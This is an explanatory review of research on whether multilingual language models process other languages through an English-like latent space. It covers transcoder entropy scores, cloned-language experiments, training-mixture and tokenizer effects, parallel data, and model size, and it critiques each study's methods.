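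| English | Each other language | English to each other language | Tokens in each other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 36 to 1 | 89 million |
| 70% | 7.5% | 9 to 1 | 266 million |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4 to 1 | 444 million |
| 20% | 20% | 1 to 1 | 710 million |
| 0% | 25% | – | 888 million |

The ratio in the 70% mixture is close to that of Apertus. Even in the 90% mixture, it is far below Llama-2's, which is in the hundreds.

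All five models used the same tokenizer, which the team trained on equal amounts of text in the five languages. A tokenizer trained mostly on English would have had more whole-word tokens for English than for the other languages, which could by itself have made English easier to decode. The team also trained four smaller models, each with 4 layers, on simple stories translated into all five languages, and examined the released model Llama-3.2-1B.

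### Cross-layer transcoders

The entries of a hidden state are hard to interpret individually, because a model represents far more concepts than a hidden state has entries. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates the model's feedforward steps using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If $h_\ell$ is the input to the feedforward network at layer $\ell$, the features at that layer are

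$$z_\ell = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some degree. From these features, the transcoder must reproduce the feedforward output $m_{\ell'}$ at every layer $\ell'$, using the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

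Training reduces the error in this reconstruction and penalises active features. In the GPT-2-style models, each layer has 24,576 features, compared with 768 entries in the hidden state. A feature from layer 3 can contribute directly to the output of layer 9, so the transcoder doesn't have to represent the same concept again at every layer in between. This makes it easier to trace how the model reaches an answer.

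Harrasse and colleagues trained the transcoders on equal amounts of text in each language, which avoids the bias towards English found in the autoencoders from earlier work on shared grammar in Aya-23.

### An entropy score for features

To measure how multilingual a feature $f$ is, the team counted the text sequences in each language $l$ that activate it, $A_l(f)$. They converted the counts to proportions and calculated the entropy:

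$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

Dividing by the highest possible value, $\log 5$, puts the score between 0 and 1. Some examples:

| Sequences that activate the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% in each of the five languages | 1 |
| 60% English, 10% in each other language | 0.76 |
| 60% Arabic, 10% in each other language | 0.76 |
| 50% English, 50% French | 0.43 |
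| All in Arabic | 0 |

For each layer, the team averaged the scores of its features, giving more weight to features active more often. They based the main results on the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly.

### Sharing without English

In the models trained on the four mixtures with English, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, and so did Llama-3.2-1B. In the 4-layer models, the score was similar at every layer, so the pattern may require a deeper network.

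A shared space therefore needs neither English nor a dominant language. Two of the five models were trained on equal shares of all the languages, and both developed a shared space. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture, but this is hard to establish from models that also had the same tokenizer and type of training text.

The experiment does not show which language the shared space is closest to. The entropy score treats all languages alike, so a feature active mostly in English gets the same score as one active mostly in Arabic. The score also describes the texts that activate a feature, whereas the logit lens describes the words that a hidden state decodes into. A feature could respond equally to all five languages and still push the model towards English words. The 90% model could therefore have the same entropy curve as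 the even one while decoding to English throughout its middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues do not report a comparison of the languages that the five models decode into.

One of their measurements does address the role of English. They calculated how many of the features specific to each language were also specific to English. This overlap rose from about 77% in the 20% mixture to 84% in the 90% mixture, which they interpret as a sign that other languages converge on English as its share grows. The figures are hard to reconcile with their definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each, which should be rare. The trend is in the direction the share explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence until someone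 explains these figures.

### English keeps an advantage at equal shares

The team also traced which features led the models to particular answers. One prompt asked for the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic version of the prompt did not activate a group of features linking men and women that most other languages activated. The Arabic prompt did activate these features in the models trained on 50% English or less, and adding them to the hidden states of the 90% model restored the correct answer. The English share seems to affect how well other languages connect to the shared features, even if it does not determine whether the model has them.

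Even when all five languages had equal shares of the training text, English prompts activated the relevant features more strongly than prompts in other languages, although the difference was smaller than in the mixtures with more English. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to tokenization. Although the tokenizer had learned from equal amounts of Arabic and English, it used an average of 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. Languages whose words were split into more tokens tended to have weaker connections from those tokens to the relevant features (a correlation of −0.82).

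This evidence comes from two simple tasks, but it counts directly against the idea that a language's share of the training text explains everything. A language whose words split neatly into meaningful pieces may be easier for a model to use, even if it makes up no more of the text than other languages.

### Cloned languages

A dominant language may still strengthen sharing where it is not required. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, tested this with an artificial second language. They gave every token in an English vocabulary a duplicate with a different number, then encoded each training text with either the original tokens or the duplicates. The two "languages" have identical grammar and meanings but no tokens in common. The models had 85 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, and trained on 1.2 billion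 tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower values are better:

| Training text | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, clone |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tokens, original only | 25.3 | – |
| A tenth of the tokens, original only | 48.4 | – |
| All the tokens, split 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| All the tokens, split 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 |

With an even split, the model did slightly worse than one trained on half of the text in a single language, so the two cloned languages did not help each other. With the uneven split, the model did far better on the rarer clone than that clone's share of the text would allow. Hidden states were also more similar across the two clones in the uneven model, as were the embeddings of equivalent tokens, which had a cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.02 in the even model.

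This suggests that a high share could produce a pivot because the model first learns the common language well, then reuses what it has learned for the rare one. But the pattern changed with ten equally common clones. The model did better on each clone than a model trained on that clone's text alone, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to learn the same language ten times. The shared space that Harrasse and colleagues found with an even five-language mixture fits this result.

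The clones are also a poor guide to real languages, which share some tokens and differ in grammar. When Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and French, the rarer language usually benefited from the more common one, but they could not establish that the imbalance caused the sharing.

### A second language also changes English

If models simply mapped other languages onto their English representations, adding a language should leave the representation of English concepts largely unchanged. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested for such changes in 40 models of 310 million parameters each. Some were trained only on English, and the others on equal amounts of English and one of eight other languages. All had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe.

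Two independently trained models use different coordinates for their hidden states, even if both are English-only. The team therefore rotated one model's representations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then tested where 1,000 other English concepts lay along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" lies between "red" and "white". With $D$ for the average difference in position, they calculated

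$$\Delta D = D(\text{English-only}, \text{bilingual}) - \bar{D}(\text{English-only}, \text{English-only})$$

The second term is the average difference between English-only models that started from different random numbers. A value above zero therefore means the second language changed English more than chance does.

The median was above zero in all four versions of the experiment. It was 0.16 to 0.18 when both models saw the same amount of English, and 0.32 to 0.53 when both had the same total training but the bilingual model saw only half as much English. Having less English may explain part of the larger difference. On average, the changes were greatest in the middle layers.

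The second language therefore affects how the middle layers of these bilingual models represent English concepts, which makes a simple English pivot less plausible in a bilingual model with equal shares. However, Mukherjee and colleagues did not vary the share, so the experiment can't show whether the effect shrinks as English becomes more dominant. The experiment also measures the positions of English concepts relative to one another, not their distance from words in the other language.

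### Russian in place of English

Researchers can separate the effect of English itself from the effect of its share of the training text by giving another language the largest share. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) did this with Russian in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, with English, Russian or an equal mixture of both as the main language. They call the main language a "pivot", meaning a language with plenty of text that helps the model learn the others, not a latent language.

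Russian is closely related to most of the languages in the Slavic group and shares its alphabet with all those in the Cyrillic group. Nevertheless, English and Russian worked about equally well as long as the main language made up no more than half of the text. Russian was slightly better from about 60%, when little text remained for the other languages. The mixture of both gave the lowest prediction error overall. (The Slavic group also included Mongolian, which is not a Slavic language, so it is not a perfectly clean test of kinship.)

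English and Russian gave similar results, as one would expect if a main language helps mostly because there is a lot of it. The results also give little support to the idea that models work best through a related language. But the experiment measured only how well the models predicted text. A model trained mainly on Russian might pivot through Russian, through English it picked up by accident, or through no language at all, and have the same prediction error in each case. Applying the logit lens to these models would be a much better test of whether the language with the most training text becomes the latent one.

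A second experiment separates the effect of English's share from the effect of the amount of other text. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on 30 languages in two ways. In the first, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less of everything else. Prediction in the other languages was stable up to about 40% English and then got worse. In the second, they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English. The results for those languages hardly changed, even when English reached 60% of the total.

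At 60% English, the first model was trained on 40 billion tokens in other languages and the second on 90 billion. Only the first did worse in those languages. If the latent language behaves like prediction error, which nobody has tested, this result would help explain why English has only a weak influence on Apertus's latent language despite its high share of the training text.

### Language directions and the vocabulary

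The training mixture could also affect the middle layers through the vocabulary. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to identify five languages from the hidden states of six released models. Each classifier learns a direction $w_L$ for every language $L$. They then assigned every token $v$ in the vocabulary to the language whose direction was most similar to the token's vector $e_v$:

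$$L(v) = \arg\max_{L} \cos(e_v, w_L)$$

Kim and Lee measured what share of the tokens assigned to Chinese were actually Chinese, at the layer where the Chinese direction attracted the most tokens. The share was 3.90% in two models trained mainly on English and 16.43% in three models whose training text was about 20% Chinese. They conclude that the training mixture has a lasting effect on the model's geometry.

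The difference may simply reflect the models' vocabularies. If the Chinese direction picked tokens at random, the match rate would equal the percentage of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, which is usually higher in models built for Chinese. Kim and Lee do not report that baseline. The French match rate was between 0.8% and 1.0% in all six models, which also seems to reflect the vocabulary more than the training mixture. The three models with more Chinese are also all from the Qwen family, so they are not independent examples.

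Developers choose the tokenizer and the training mixture together, and models trained on more Chinese text usually have more whole Chinese words in their vocabulary. Someone comparing released models could therefore easily mistake the effect of those words for a change in how the model works.

### Translations that go through English

Translated training text that mostly pairs English with other languages, as in EuroLLM, could also make English the pivot, even if English makes up only a modest share of the total.

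Translated training text has little effect on whether languages share a representation space. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Paired translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. All four models developed a shared space in the middle layers and ended with about the same degree of alignment. The translations seemed to speed up sharing early in training and slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons.

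Translation itself depends much more on paired text. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models on English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). Removing all documents that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the text, cut the average translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation) from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about 0.3% of the original text, raised it to 20.2. Scores on other tasks fell much less, by about 10% on questions that required two languages and by at most 4% on general understanding and reasoning.

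Shao and colleagues found that the missing documents mainly affected the alignment of individual words and left the alignment of whole sentences largely intact. Many latent-language experiments ask a model to translate single words. If translated text shapes how words map onto each other, English-centred translation pairs could produce an English pivot in these experiments but have little influence elsewhere, and EuroLLM should be especially prone to this effect.

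Neither study tests this directly, because each model learned only English and one other language, and a pivot needs a third. *OpenSeal* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It applies the logit lens to a Chinese cloze task throughout the training of two 7-billion-parameter models. One model's multilingual training used only paired translations, and the other's used general multilingual text. English dominated the intermediate layers of both. In the model trained with translations, Chinese overtook English in the deeper layers only late in training. An English phase is therefore not limited to models trained on translations, though translations may prolong it.

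### Model size

Small models might rely on English because they have no room for separate representations of each language, as Schut and colleagues suggested. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, compared three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to calculate

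$$R = \log \frac{p(\text{answers in the language of the question})}{p(\text{the same answers in English})}$$

A negative $R$ means that the English versions are more probable. In the smaller models, $R$ was negative in the middle layers and became positive again near the output. In the largest Gemma model, the versions in the language of the question were more probable from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to work in the language of the prompt, while smaller ones work in a shared space close to English.

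The test favours the language of the question because the prompt lists the possible answers only in that language. A larger model may simply be better at keeping track of the listed answers. The lack of such a list in Schut and colleagues' prompts could also explain why they found English behind 70% of the words that Gemma-2-27B wrote in other languages. Developers also often train the larger models in a family on more text, so a comparison within one family does not fully isolate the effect of size.

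Steering gives some independent support. Adding a vector that pointed from the question's language towards English improved the accuracy of the smallest Gemma model, and adding the opposite vector reduced it. The larger models improved less, as one would expect if they depend less on English, though Lim and colleagues note that they may also have had less room to improve.

Size cannot explain why English is weaker in Apertus than in Llama-2, because Bayazit and colleagues compared versions of similar size, with 8 and 7 billion parameters respectively. Size is a bigger problem for the controlled experiments of Harrasse and colleagues, whose models have 178 million parameters, about forty times fewer. If small models favour English because they lack capacity, the effect of the English share may be quite different at that size than at 8 billion parameters.
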